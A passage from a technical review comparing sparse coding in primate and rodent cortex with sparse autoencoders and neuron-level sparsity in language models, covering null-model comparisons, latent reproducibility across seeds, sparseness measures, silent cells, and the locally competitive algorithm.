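| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with the frozen versions across two models and three layers. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20, even though each comparison used only three training runs. Korznikov and colleagues therefore overstated the result when they concluded that the frozen versions match fully trained SAEs.

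The close match in readability (0.90 and 0.88) also comes from the version that restricts training least. The activations of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A dictionary element that must keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start still has considerable room to learn, because it can reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Its encoder weights, which help determine when the latent activates, are entirely free, and the readability score depends on those activations. When the encoder weights were random, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. The close match therefore shows that latents can be readable without accurate dictionary elements, but not that training the SAE contributes nothing.

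A simulation in the same study shows why good reconstruction is also weak evidence. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were far more common than others, as in real text. Four SAE designs, given the correct number of latents and sparsity, each explained 71 percent of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues described their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs".

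### How many latents recur

If latents correspond to units that the language model uses, researchers should find much the same latents each time they train an SAE. A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed the seed but kept the data and their order the same. Because latents have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair the latents of two SAEs one-to-one and maximize the average similarity between partners. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the dictionary elements. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

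Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained from different seeds on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, shared only 42 percent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Training more SAEs increased the share of latents with a match, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more latents or a higher k.

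Latents that appeared with more training seeds had higher description scores on average, but some unmatched latents were also readable. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A readable latent may therefore be missing from an SAE trained with another seed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs usefully divide up the activations but don't give a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

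Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar dictionary element. On average, a latent recurred in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, but many latents recurred in almost all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

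The 75 percent is not directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent, because it comes from smaller SAEs and a looser matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both kinds of measure. The looser one is the share of latents with a sufficiently similar dictionary element in the other SAE, and the stricter one also requires the encoder weights to match.

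Recurrence also depended on the SAE's design. The table compares TopK with ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs at similar levels of sparsity. The ReLU SAEs use a sparsity penalty, like those of Bricken and colleagues, and the JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| Design | Variance explained | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% of runs |
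|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The unstable latents were less important. In the TopK SAEs, they were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The word "substring" was more common in descriptions of unstable latents than of stable ones (39 percent compared with 11 percent), and "phrase" was less common (4 percent compared with 32 percent).

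### Recurring subspaces

Latents that don't recur across SAEs may still reflect something real in the model. Suppose a model represents some property by a position in a plane, and an SAE covers that plane with three latents spaced 120 degrees apart. Any point in the plane is then a sum of at most two of them with positive coefficients. Another SAE might cover the plane equally well with three latents rotated by 60 degrees from the first set. The closest pairs between the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of the latents recur by the usual threshold of 0.7, even though both SAEs cover the same plane.

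Gerasimov and colleagues showed this effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the 80 features outside the plane recurred almost perfectly across seeds, while latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the directions that together captured most of the variation among unstable latents in one run also did so in other runs. However, the unstable latents spread over about 60 percent of the available dimensions by the researchers' measure, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones. Finding so large a subspace again in other runs is much weaker evidence than finding the same plane again would be. The researchers acknowledged that they had not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

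### Does more data help?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule to compare SAEs trained on smaller samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the share of latents that matched the reference for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that sets the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token.

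| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The automated description scores barely reflected this improvement. For BatchTopK, the reference SAE scored only 0.03 higher than the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens, even though only 2 percent of the latents matched. The SAEs had learned largely different latents that were almost equally readable, so Ghosh and colleagues recommended checking reproducibility explicitly whenever researchers study individual latents.

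Their experiment compared different amounts of data, not different seeds, so it can't show whether separate runs would agree if given enough data. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that they would not. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent.

### The case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most developed argument that SAEs do find a model's own units. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most K features from a much larger set of M, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least 2K elements for some inputs. For example, if trees and pavements usually occur together, a dictionary can save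 space with a single element for "tree beside a pavement". But describing a tree on its own then takes that element plus another that cancels the pavement.

Another theorem covers SAEs with fewer latents than the model has features. Under suitable conditions, such an SAE recovers the most common features, and a larger one keeps those and adds rarer ones. This could explain why larger SAEs differ more from one another, since their additional latents would correspond to rarer features, which are harder to learn.

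Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors:

- **Latents in a small SAE should persist in all larger ones.** About 70 percent of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger size up to 131,000.
- **SAEs trained on different kinds of text should share latents.** Pairs of SAEs shared between 26 and 59 percent. Principal component analysis mostly gave 0 percent and never more than 15.
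- **Large SAEs should contain both broad features and their subtypes.** In three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, recovery at every level was best in one of the two largest sizes. Some broad features disappeared at middle sizes and then returned.

The return of broad features is the most impressive of these results, because earlier work had suggested that latents split into narrower ones as SAEs grow. But 70 percent of 4,000 latents is only about 2 percent of the latents in the largest SAE, so the rest could still differ greatly between SAEs. The comparison with principal component analysis also tests the method rather than the model. Different kinds of text have much in common, so SAEs trained on an embedding model with random weights might share latents too.

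### What each design can find

SAEs trained with different seeds might find the same latents because they share a design, so their agreement is limited evidence that the model uses those latents. Principal component analysis, for example, returns the same components every time it runs on the same data, whether or not a model uses them.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE design rests on an assumption about how concepts are arranged in a model's activations. They borrow the term "receptive field" from neuroscience for the set of activations that turn a latent on. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A single latent can therefore isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from all the others.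 For example, three concepts might lie along the same direction, with strengths below 1, between 1 and 2, and above 2. A single latent could then isolate the weakest or the strongest, but not the middle one.

A TopK SAE keeps only the k latents with the highest scores, so whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own. This gives the latents' receptive fields more flexible shapes. If the encoder has no offsets, doubling the input doubles every score and leaves the same latents active, so a latent can distinguish concepts by their direction but not by their strength. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions. But some concepts appear to need only one dimension, while language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two.

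Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and real activations, and found that SAEs systematically missed concepts that violated the SAEs' assumptions. They also built a new design, SpaDE, that allows curved boundaries and concepts with different numbers of dimensions, and it identified concepts that the others missed. The absence of a latent is therefore poor evidence that the language model lacks the concept. A latent that recurs across several designs with different assumptions is better evidence that the model has the concept than one that recurs only across random seeds of the same design.

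### Whether random networks undermine trained ones

One could reply that the experiments with random language models show only that text is sparse. A latent in a trained model might still reflect something the model learned, whatever latents a random model has. Heap and colleagues accept this and do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

The reply is correct about what the latents might be, but it does not make the score good evidence that a latent reflects learning. Suppose that 80 percent of latents that reflect learning pass a readability test, as do 76 percent of the others. If the odds that a particular latent reflects learning were even before the test, a pass raises them only to about 1.05 to 1. A trained model, like a random one, has a consistent vector for each token, so a latent that responds to one word could arise in both for the same reason.

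Other measures do separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues found latents that combined high entropy with a high score only in trained models. Trained and random models also differ in how often the same latents recur across separate SAE training runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving mostly unstable ones, although the SAEs could still achieve high detection scores. This supports the view that many latents in the trained model depend on what it learned. It also fits poorly with the idea that random layers simply pass on the sparse structure of text, because separate runs should then agree at least on latents for the most common words.

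The reply does not apply to Korznikov and colleagues' results, because they studied trained language models and restricted only the SAE. Answering their comparison requires showing how far the fully trained SAE outperforms the restricted ones.

Researchers who claim that latents are readable should report how far the SAE's score exceeds the scores of both kinds of null model, using the same text, scoring method and SAE settings throughout. In Korznikov and colleagues' study, the informative figures are the 0.02 advantage over the soft-frozen decoder and the much larger advantage over the frozen encoder, not the score of 0.90. Researchers should also report the share of latents that recur, the number of seeds, the matching rule and the threshold. For a claim about a single latent, the relevant figure is how often that latent recurs, because one TopK SAE can contain thousands of latents that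 almost always recur and more than a thousand that almost never do.

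## How sparse is the activity?

Edge-like receptive fields and readable latents are evidence about what units respond to. Sparse coding also requires that only a few units are active for any one input. Active units are hard to count because a cortical neuron often fires a little without any stimulus, and in most current language models a neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero. Researchers therefore have to choose a measure of sparseness, and different measures can give different results for the same activity.

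### Measures of sparseness

The most common measure in studies of cortex, usually named after Treves and Rolls, takes a set of n responses r and compares the square of their mean with the mean of their squares. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1:

S = [1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/n)

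If all the responses are equal, the two quantities are the same and S is 0. If only one response is above zero, the ratio of the two quantities is 1/n and S is 1. Doubling every response leaves S unchanged.

If one of ten units fires at 10 spikes per second and the others are silent, the mean rate is 1 and the mean of the squared rates is 10, so S = (1 − 0.1)/0.9 = 1. Adding a baseline of 1 spike per second to all ten units raises the mean to 2 and the mean of the squares to 13, so S = (1 − 4/13)/0.9 = 0.77. The active unit still fires 10 spikes per second more than the others, but S has dropped by almost a quarter.

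Kurtosis, which Olshausen and Field used for their coefficients, depends on how far the responses lie from their mean. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, calculate it as

K = Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)⁴ / ((N − 1)s⁴) − 3

where r̄ is the mean response, s the standard deviation and N the number of cells. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 0 by this formula. A third option is to count the units above some threshold, such as half of the largest response. The table applies all three to simple cases.

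| Responses | S | Kurtosis | Share above half the largest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit at 10, nine at 0 | 1 | 4.3 | 10% |
| One unit at 11, nine at 1 | 0.77 | 4.3 | 10% |
| Five units at 10, five at 0 | 0.56 | −2.1 | 50% |
| One unit at 10, ninety-nine at 0 | 1 | 94 | 1% |

A shared baseline affects S but not kurtosis. But kurtosis depends heavily on the number of units, because a small group can't contain very rare events. In V1 recordings with natural images, Lehky and colleagues found a kurtosis of 3.0 for a group of 66 cells and −0.6 for a group of ten. When they matched the group sizes, the difference almost disappeared.

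### Lifetime and population sparseness

The formula for S works for one unit's responses to many inputs (lifetime sparseness) and for many units' responses to one input (population sparseness). Most early studies recorded one cell at a time, so they measured lifetime sparseness and inferred population sparseness from it. The next table shows why this inference can fail.

| | Image A | Image B | Image C | Image D | Lifetime S |
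|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Unit 2 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Unit 3 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Unit 4 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Population S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Every unit is highly selective, but all four prefer the same image, so the population is never sparse. If each unit preferred a different image, both kinds of sparseness would be 0.90. Willmore and colleagues calculated both for their model of V1 and warned that the two are surprisingly poorly correlated for some codes.

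### Stimulation beyond the receptive field

Vinje and Gallant recorded from 61 V1 cells in two awake macaques. Their films imitated what a cell would receive as an animal looked around a photograph, with simulated eye movements between brief fixations. The films showed a circular patch of the photograph, one to four times as wide as the cell's receptive field. The larger patches also covered the area around the field, where a stimulus cannot make the cell fire by itself but can change the cell's response to what lies inside the field.

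| Width of patch, in receptive fields | Lifetime S, by film frame | Lifetime S, by fixation | Kurtosis of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 23% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 42% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 45% | 10.2 |

Sparseness increased with patch size by every measure. The surround mostly suppressed responses but sometimes enhanced them. The experiment probably underestimated the increase, because the edge of the smallest patch may have made responses sparser. When the researchers drew a white ring where that edge had been in the largest films, sparseness rose by an average of 8 percent in 12 cells.

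The choice of time window matters almost as much as the size of the patch. A frame lasted only 13.8 milliseconds, and cells often fired briefly at the start of a fixation and then quietened, so averaging over each fixation lowered S by about 17 to 19 points. Random variation in spike counts can also inflate the values for single frames. A cell that fires at a constant 7 spikes per second whatever the image, with random (Poisson) timing, has no selectivity. Yet if its responses are averaged over 20 showings, as in one of Vinje and Gallant's examples, its expected single-frame S is about 33 percent. If the surround halves the firing rate throughout, S rises to about 50 percent. With averaging over fixations of 350 milliseconds, the two values are only about 2 and 4 percent. The increase from 23 to 45 percent in the fixation analysis is therefore the better evidence that the surround makes cells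 more selective.

In 22 cells, sequences of random gratings gave values of S that did not differ significantly from those for the films, so the increase was not specific to natural images. Vinje and Gallant suggested that the oriented patterns in both stimuli might be enough to produce sparse responses. This result weakens the link to theory, because Olshausen and Field's model explains sparse activity by a match between the dictionary and the structure of natural scenes.

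Sparseness also depends on the animal's behaviour. In 11 cells, responses were slightly sparser when the monkeys moved their own eyes than when they watched films of the same views. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (Ito, Joana and colleagues, 2022) compared responses to an image that appeared suddenly with responses at each fixation as the monkeys explored it. Of 217 V1 cells, 116 responded to the sudden image and 187 to fixations. Lifetime sparseness was significantly higher during exploration only in the upper layers of the cortex. Because more cells responded during exploration even though those in the upper layers were more selective, the number of responsive cells is a poor substitute for either kind of sparseness.

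### Imaging about a thousand cells

Population sparseness is easier to measure if the experimenter can see many cells at once. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports the activity of 1,225 cells in one awake macaque and 982 in another, each group in a square of cortex 0.85 millimetres across. The researchers gave the cells a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, then showed each monkey 2,250 natural images three times.

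On average, an image drove 0.49 percent of the first monkey's cells, or about six, above half of their own peak response. In the second monkey, the average was 0.42 percent, or about four cells. Tang and colleagues did not use S, because it is sensitive to two problems with calcium imaging: the method misses much of a cell's activity below 10 spikes per second, and its baseline is uncertain. Their figure of 0.5 percent therefore can't be compared directly with Vinje and Gallant's 62 percent.

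They also measured lifetime sparseness with the same threshold. A typical cell exceeded half its peak for 0.49 percent of the images in the first monkey and 0.41 percent in the second. The close agreement with population sparseness follows from arithmetic, although Tang and colleagues treated it as a finding. Both averages count the pairs of cell and image that pass the threshold and divide by the total number of pairs. In the table of four units above, both averages are 25 percent, even though all the units respond together. Tang and colleagues found better evidence for population sparseness by ranking the cells' responses to each image. The ranked responses always had a sharp peak, with a few strong responses and many weak ones.

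The percentage also depends on the number of images, because a cell's largest response tends to be higher when it is shown more of them. If a cell's responses followed an exponential distribution, about 9 percent of them would exceed half the maximum in a set of 100 images, but only about 2 percent in a set of 2,250. Compared with such a cell, the cells that Tang and colleagues imaged were about four times as selective, a more modest result than 0.5 percent suggests. Other distributions with rare strong responses would give different reference values.

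A very small share of the responses carried much of the information about the image, but responses below the threshold carried some too. A decoder that used all the cells' responses identified the image in 54 percent of trials in the first monkey and 38 percent in the second, compared with 0.04 percent for guessing. With only the strongest 0.5 percent of responses, accuracy fell to 28 and 21 percent. Removing just those responses also cut accuracy by about half. To reach 99 percent of its full accuracy, the decoder needed the strongest 40 percent of responses in one monkey and the strongest 30 percent in the other.

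### Cells that are active whatever the image

A population can also have high population sparseness because the same few cells are active all the time. Suppose that unit 1 in the earlier table responds at 20 to every image and the other three units always respond at 1. Population S is then 0.90 for every image, but you can't tell from the activity which image is present. Lehky and colleagues call this "pseudosparseness". They measure it by correlating the cells' responses to one image with the same cells' responses to another, then averaging over all pairs of images. In their simulations, populations with average correlations of 0 and 1 had the same kurtosis, 1.705.

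They then reanalysed 12 sets of recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex and found an index between 0.59 and 0.98 in every set. For natural images in V1, it was 0.78 in one monkey and 0.67 in another. If we treat each response as a fixed level for the cell plus an independent effect of the image, an index of 0.78 means fixed differences between cells account for 78 percent of the variance, so kurtosis would mostly describe those differences. Each cell's average response was also almost the same for gratings as for natural images, with a correlation of about 0.99 across cells.

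Lehky and colleagues traced the effect mainly to baseline activity. In their model, removing differences in baseline activity between cells lowered the index from 0.74 to 0.33, and a wider range of stimuli lowered it further. A high index can therefore reflect a narrow choice of images as well as a property of the cortex.

The objection is serious for Vinje and Gallant's kurtosis values, because they pooled the responses of all cells to all images. If four units see four images and each responds at 20 to a different image and at 1 to the rest, the pooled data contain four responses of 20 and twelve of 1. The pooled data are the same if one unit responds at 20 to every image and the other three always respond at 1. The objection does not affect lifetime sparseness, which would be zero for a cell that responded equally to everything. Vinje and Gallant also compared pairs of cells that had seen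 nearly the same film, treating each cell's responses over time as a vector. The angle between two cells' vectors would be zero if the cells differed only in their overall level of activity. The average angle rose from 51 degrees with the smallest patch to 67 degrees with the largest.

Tang and colleagues avoid the problem in a different way, by counting a cell as active when its response is above half of its own peak. A cell that responds equally to every image passes that threshold every time, so a purely pseudosparse population would count as fully active. But a separate threshold for each cell hides real differences in activity between cells, and Lehky and colleagues warn that dividing each cell's responses by their mean pushes the index artificially towards zero. When Tang and colleagues repeated their decoding with thresholds relative to each cell's peak, they needed the top 1.5 percent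 of responses, instead of the top 0.5 percent, to reach half of full accuracy.

An index of zero is also a strict standard for a real brain, because some cells fire much more than others. Cells in a population could differ greatly in baseline firing, and the population could still signal each image with a small, distinct group of cells. The results of Lehky and colleagues show that high kurtosis across cells is not enough to establish such a code, but they do not rule one out in V1.

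### The cells that electrodes miss

All of these percentages depend on which cells the researchers count. An ordinary electrode sits outside the cells and picks up spikes from those nearby. Software then sorts the spikes by shape and assigns each group to one cell. A cell that never fires goes undetected, and according to *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns*, the software needs tens of spikes to identify a new cell. Experimenters who can move the electrode also tend to look for the most responsive cells. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* estimates that about 100 cells lie close enough to an electrode to be detected, but studies generally report fewer than ten. Silent cells, tissue damage and electrical insulation by the probe may each explain part of this gap.

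Failing to record silent cells can make activity look much less sparse than it is. If ten recorded cells respond equally to an image, S is 0, but if 90 unrecorded cells nearby were silent, S for all 100 would be 0.91.

In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) avoided most of this bias by pressing a glass pipette against one cell at a time. This method finds cells by contact, whether or not they fire. They played tones, sweeps, noise and natural sounds to awake rats. At any moment, fewer than 5 percent of cells fired more than 20 spikes per second above their baseline, and half of the cells tested did not respond detectably to any stimulus. They described the threshold of 20 spikes per second as arbitrary; in their 50-millisecond window, it corresponds to one extra spike.

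Activity was also very uneven without sound. About 16 percent of the cells produced half of the spontaneous spikes, which is the kind of fixed difference that leads to pseudosparseness. Researchers using a similar method found even more silent cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports that 163 of 190 recordings in exploring rats came from silent cells.

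Imaging does not fully remove the bias. Many cells in Tang and colleagues' recordings were too dim to see at rest, so the researchers located cells by their responses. They therefore did not count cells that stayed inactive for all 2,250 images, and the true share of active cells may be below 0.5 percent.

It is less clear whether silent cells should count as evidence for sparse coding. A silent cell may respond to something the experimenter did not show, as expected if the code is sparse. Or it may contribute nothing to vision or hearing, in which case including it makes the activity look sparser even though the code is no more selective. A study that can detect silent cells should report its results with and without them.

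### Reference values

There is no agreed value of S, or of any other measure, above which activity counts as sparse. Zylberberg and colleagues made this point about the cortex and added that relative changes, such as the effect of larger images, are easier to interpret. A single value can be misleading, as simple distributions show. If responses follow an exponential distribution, S is 0.5. If they come from Gaussian noise with the negative half set to zero, as a ReLU does, S is 0.68. That is higher than the average of 0.62 for Vinje and Gallant's largest films, although half of the units are active and none of them encodes anything.

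Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, did use an explicit reference, the exponential distribution. They recorded from 453 cells in V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area, as macaques viewed thousands of natural images. They trained neural networks to predict each cell's responses and used the networks to estimate responses to 1.2 million images. They then calculated the skewness of each cell's estimated responses. Skewness is high when a few responses are much stronger than the rest. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, so they called cells below 2 non-sparse.

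Both areas contained many cells on each side of this cut-off, with no gap separating them into two types. Cells with a higher baseline tended to be less sparse, and their responses fell below the baseline for some images and rose above it for others. Karantzas and colleagues acknowledged that they used the cut-off for convenience. Their networks' estimates of skewness agreed only moderately with the recorded responses (correlations of 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4).

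These results are compatible with those of Tang and colleagues, who imaged only layer 2. Karantzas and colleagues used probes that pass through the cortex and record spikes from outside the cells, so they probably missed the quietest cells. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* cites several other recordings that found responses in mouse and monkey V1 to be neither sparse nor confined to a few dimensions. The evidence supports the claim that many V1 cells respond strongly to few natural images, especially in the upper layers, but it is too mixed to give a single figure for how sparse V1 is.

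### Sparsity that the trainer chooses

In a language model, researchers can read every unit's activation exactly, so none go undetected. But the most quoted sparsity figures describe sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose sparsity the trainer chooses. The documentation for *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, for example, lists 40,960 latents and a k of 128, so at most 0.3 percent of the latents can be active on any token. That is a smaller share than Tang and colleagues measured in V1, but an SAE trained with these settings on a language model with random weights would give the same share, because the trainer sets k. In SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the trainer controls the number of active latents less directly, through the penalty's weight λ.

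A better test compares how well a sparse description fits the activations with how well it fits other kinds of data. Deng, Tao and Benton made an early attempt at this in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023). They developed measures of how well sparse coding had worked and checked them on artificial data whose true sparsity they knew. The measures could distinguish sparse combinations of features from several other kinds of data. In language models, sparse combinations of features described the activations significantly better than they described control datasets, and the activations seemed sparsest in the first and last layers. These results support the claim that the activations have a sparse description, but they don't show whether the model's own units are sparsely active.

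### Removing the weakest model neurons

The second question is easy to answer for some older language models, because their model neurons are either off or on. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied one such family, OPT, with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The early layers were sparse, and many of their model neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. These "dead" neurons resemble the silent cells of the cortex, except that researchers can count them all. As with silent cells, including them lowers the share of active neurons whether or not the others are selective.

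Newer models mostly use smoother functions, which give almost every model neuron some small activation. Researchers can instead test how many activations are needed to preserve the model's performance. Tigges and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many smaller networks called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token, and one additional expert, the shared expert, is always active. For every token, the researchers kept the strongest activations in the selected experts and set the remaining 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent.

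The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If the loss started at 2, for example, a 2.9 percent rise would reduce that probability by about 6 percent on average. So most of the weak activations, even combined, matter little for ordinary prediction. Tigges and colleagues call this functional sparsity. It differs from S, which depends only on the sizes of the activations, not on the effect of removing them.

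The figure of 92.2 percent also depends on what counts as a unit. According to inneratom-ai, the procedure kept 320 of the 4,096 model neurons in each layer's selected experts and left the shared expert untouched. If the shared expert's neurons are counted too, the same procedure keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping about 12 percent is enough to stay within the same rise in loss. Counting the experts that the router did not select would lower the share kept, just as counting silent cells lowers the share of active cells in cortex.

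inneratom-ai's comparison of 23 models, described earlier, allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9 percent. Seventeen of the models were dense, which means they use all of each MLP layer for every token. The pattern in Gemma 3 appeared in all four dense families. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
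| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Results from the experts in mixture-of-experts models may not carry over to dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that model neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models. In a post on two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens by k-means clustering made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet applied this check to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

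As with the cortex, a reference value would make the share easier to interpret. If a layer's activations were Gaussian, with no sparse structure, the strongest 7.8 percent would still contain about 38 percent of the total squared activity. To get a comparable figure for a real model, researchers could rotate the activations at random, keep the strongest 7.8 percent of the rotated values, rotate back and measure the loss. The rotation preserves all the information but removes any special role of individual neurons. If the loss then rose by much more than 2.9 percent, the sparsity would be specific to the individual neurons.

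### Model neurons compared with latents

Arora and colleagues compared units within one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a narrow task: choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Their measure was the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. They estimated how much each unit contributed to this difference, kept the units with the largest contributions, and fixed every other unit at its average activation. They called the units they kept a circuit and tested it in two ways:

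- **Faithfulness:** how much of the difference remains when only the circuit works normally. The ideal value is 1.
- **Completeness:** how much remains when everything except the circuit works normally. The ideal value is 0.

Suppose the difference is 4 in the full model and 0 with every unit fixed. A circuit that gives 3.8 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.95. If the rest of the model gives 0.2, the completeness is 0.05.

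About 200 model neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. This made neurons about as sparse a basis as the latents of SAEs trained on the same model, contrary to what earlier comparisons had suggested. Arora and colleagues attributed the difference to two choices of method. The first was to use the neurons' activations. Earlier work had used the output of the MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons, and switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This comparison comes close to the rotation test, because the individual numbers in the output, unlike the activations, have no special role in the layer's computation. The second choice was to estimate contributions with a better method, RelP, which closed the remaining gap with the latents.

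The 200 neurons are consistent with inneratom-ai's table, where models of similar size needed more than 100,000 neurons per token. Arora and colleagues measured only the difference between two verb forms and left everything else at its average. Predicting the next word takes far more neurons because it also depends on the topic, the style and the rest of the grammar. A small circuit shows that one behaviour depends on few units, which is a weaker claim than that few units matter on each token.

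### What a claim of sparse activity should state

Researchers should name the measure and any threshold, including whether the threshold is the same for all units or relative to each unit's peak. They should describe the inputs and the time window or, for a language model, the text and the unit of text. They should say which units they counted, and give results with and without those that never respond. They should also give a reference value from a null model of the same size, such as shuffled responses, a simple distribution or a rotated set of activations. Tigges and colleagues, for example, would report that keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts, with the shared expert intact, raises the loss on a named set of texts by 2.9 percent, and would also give the rise for the same number of rotated activations.

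## Lateral inhibition and settling over time in cortex

A network can produce sparse activity by applying a threshold to each unit independently, but computing a sparse code requires selecting among alternative descriptions of each input. In models of cortex, this selection happens through lateral inhibition, in which units suppress others at the same stage of processing until only a few remain active. Experimenters can measure which V1 cells this suppression affects and test it by stimulating individual cells.

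### The locally competitive algorithm

Units need to compete when dictionary elements overlap, because a single pattern in the input then drives several units, which represent it more than once. If all the elements were at right angles to one another, each unit could find its own coefficient independently. An overcomplete dictionary rules this out, because a space with 256 dimensions has room for only 256 directions at right angles to one another. Larger dictionaries make the overlap worse. Paiton (2019), in *Analysis and applications of the Locally Competitive Algorithm*, compared networks with two, three and four times as many units as pixels and found that the elements lay closer together in the larger networks.

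In 2008, Christopher Rozell and colleagues proposed a network that removes this duplication, the locally competitive algorithm (LCA). Each unit k has an internal state uₖ, comparable to a cell's membrane potential, and an output aₖ, comparable to its firing rate. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, use a version in which outputs can't be negative:

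τ duₖ/dt = bₖ − uₖ − Σₙ Gₖₙaₙ  (summed over all units n except k)

aₖ = max(0, uₖ − λ)

The terms work as follows:

- **Drive:** bₖ = dₖ·x is the match between the input and the unit's dictionary element.
- **Leak:** −uₖ pulls the state back towards zero, so it settles instead of growing without limit.
- **Inhibition:** every other active unit subtracts its own output multiplied by the overlap between the two elements, Gₖₙ = dₖ·dₙ.
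- **Threshold:** the unit stays silent until its state exceeds λ.

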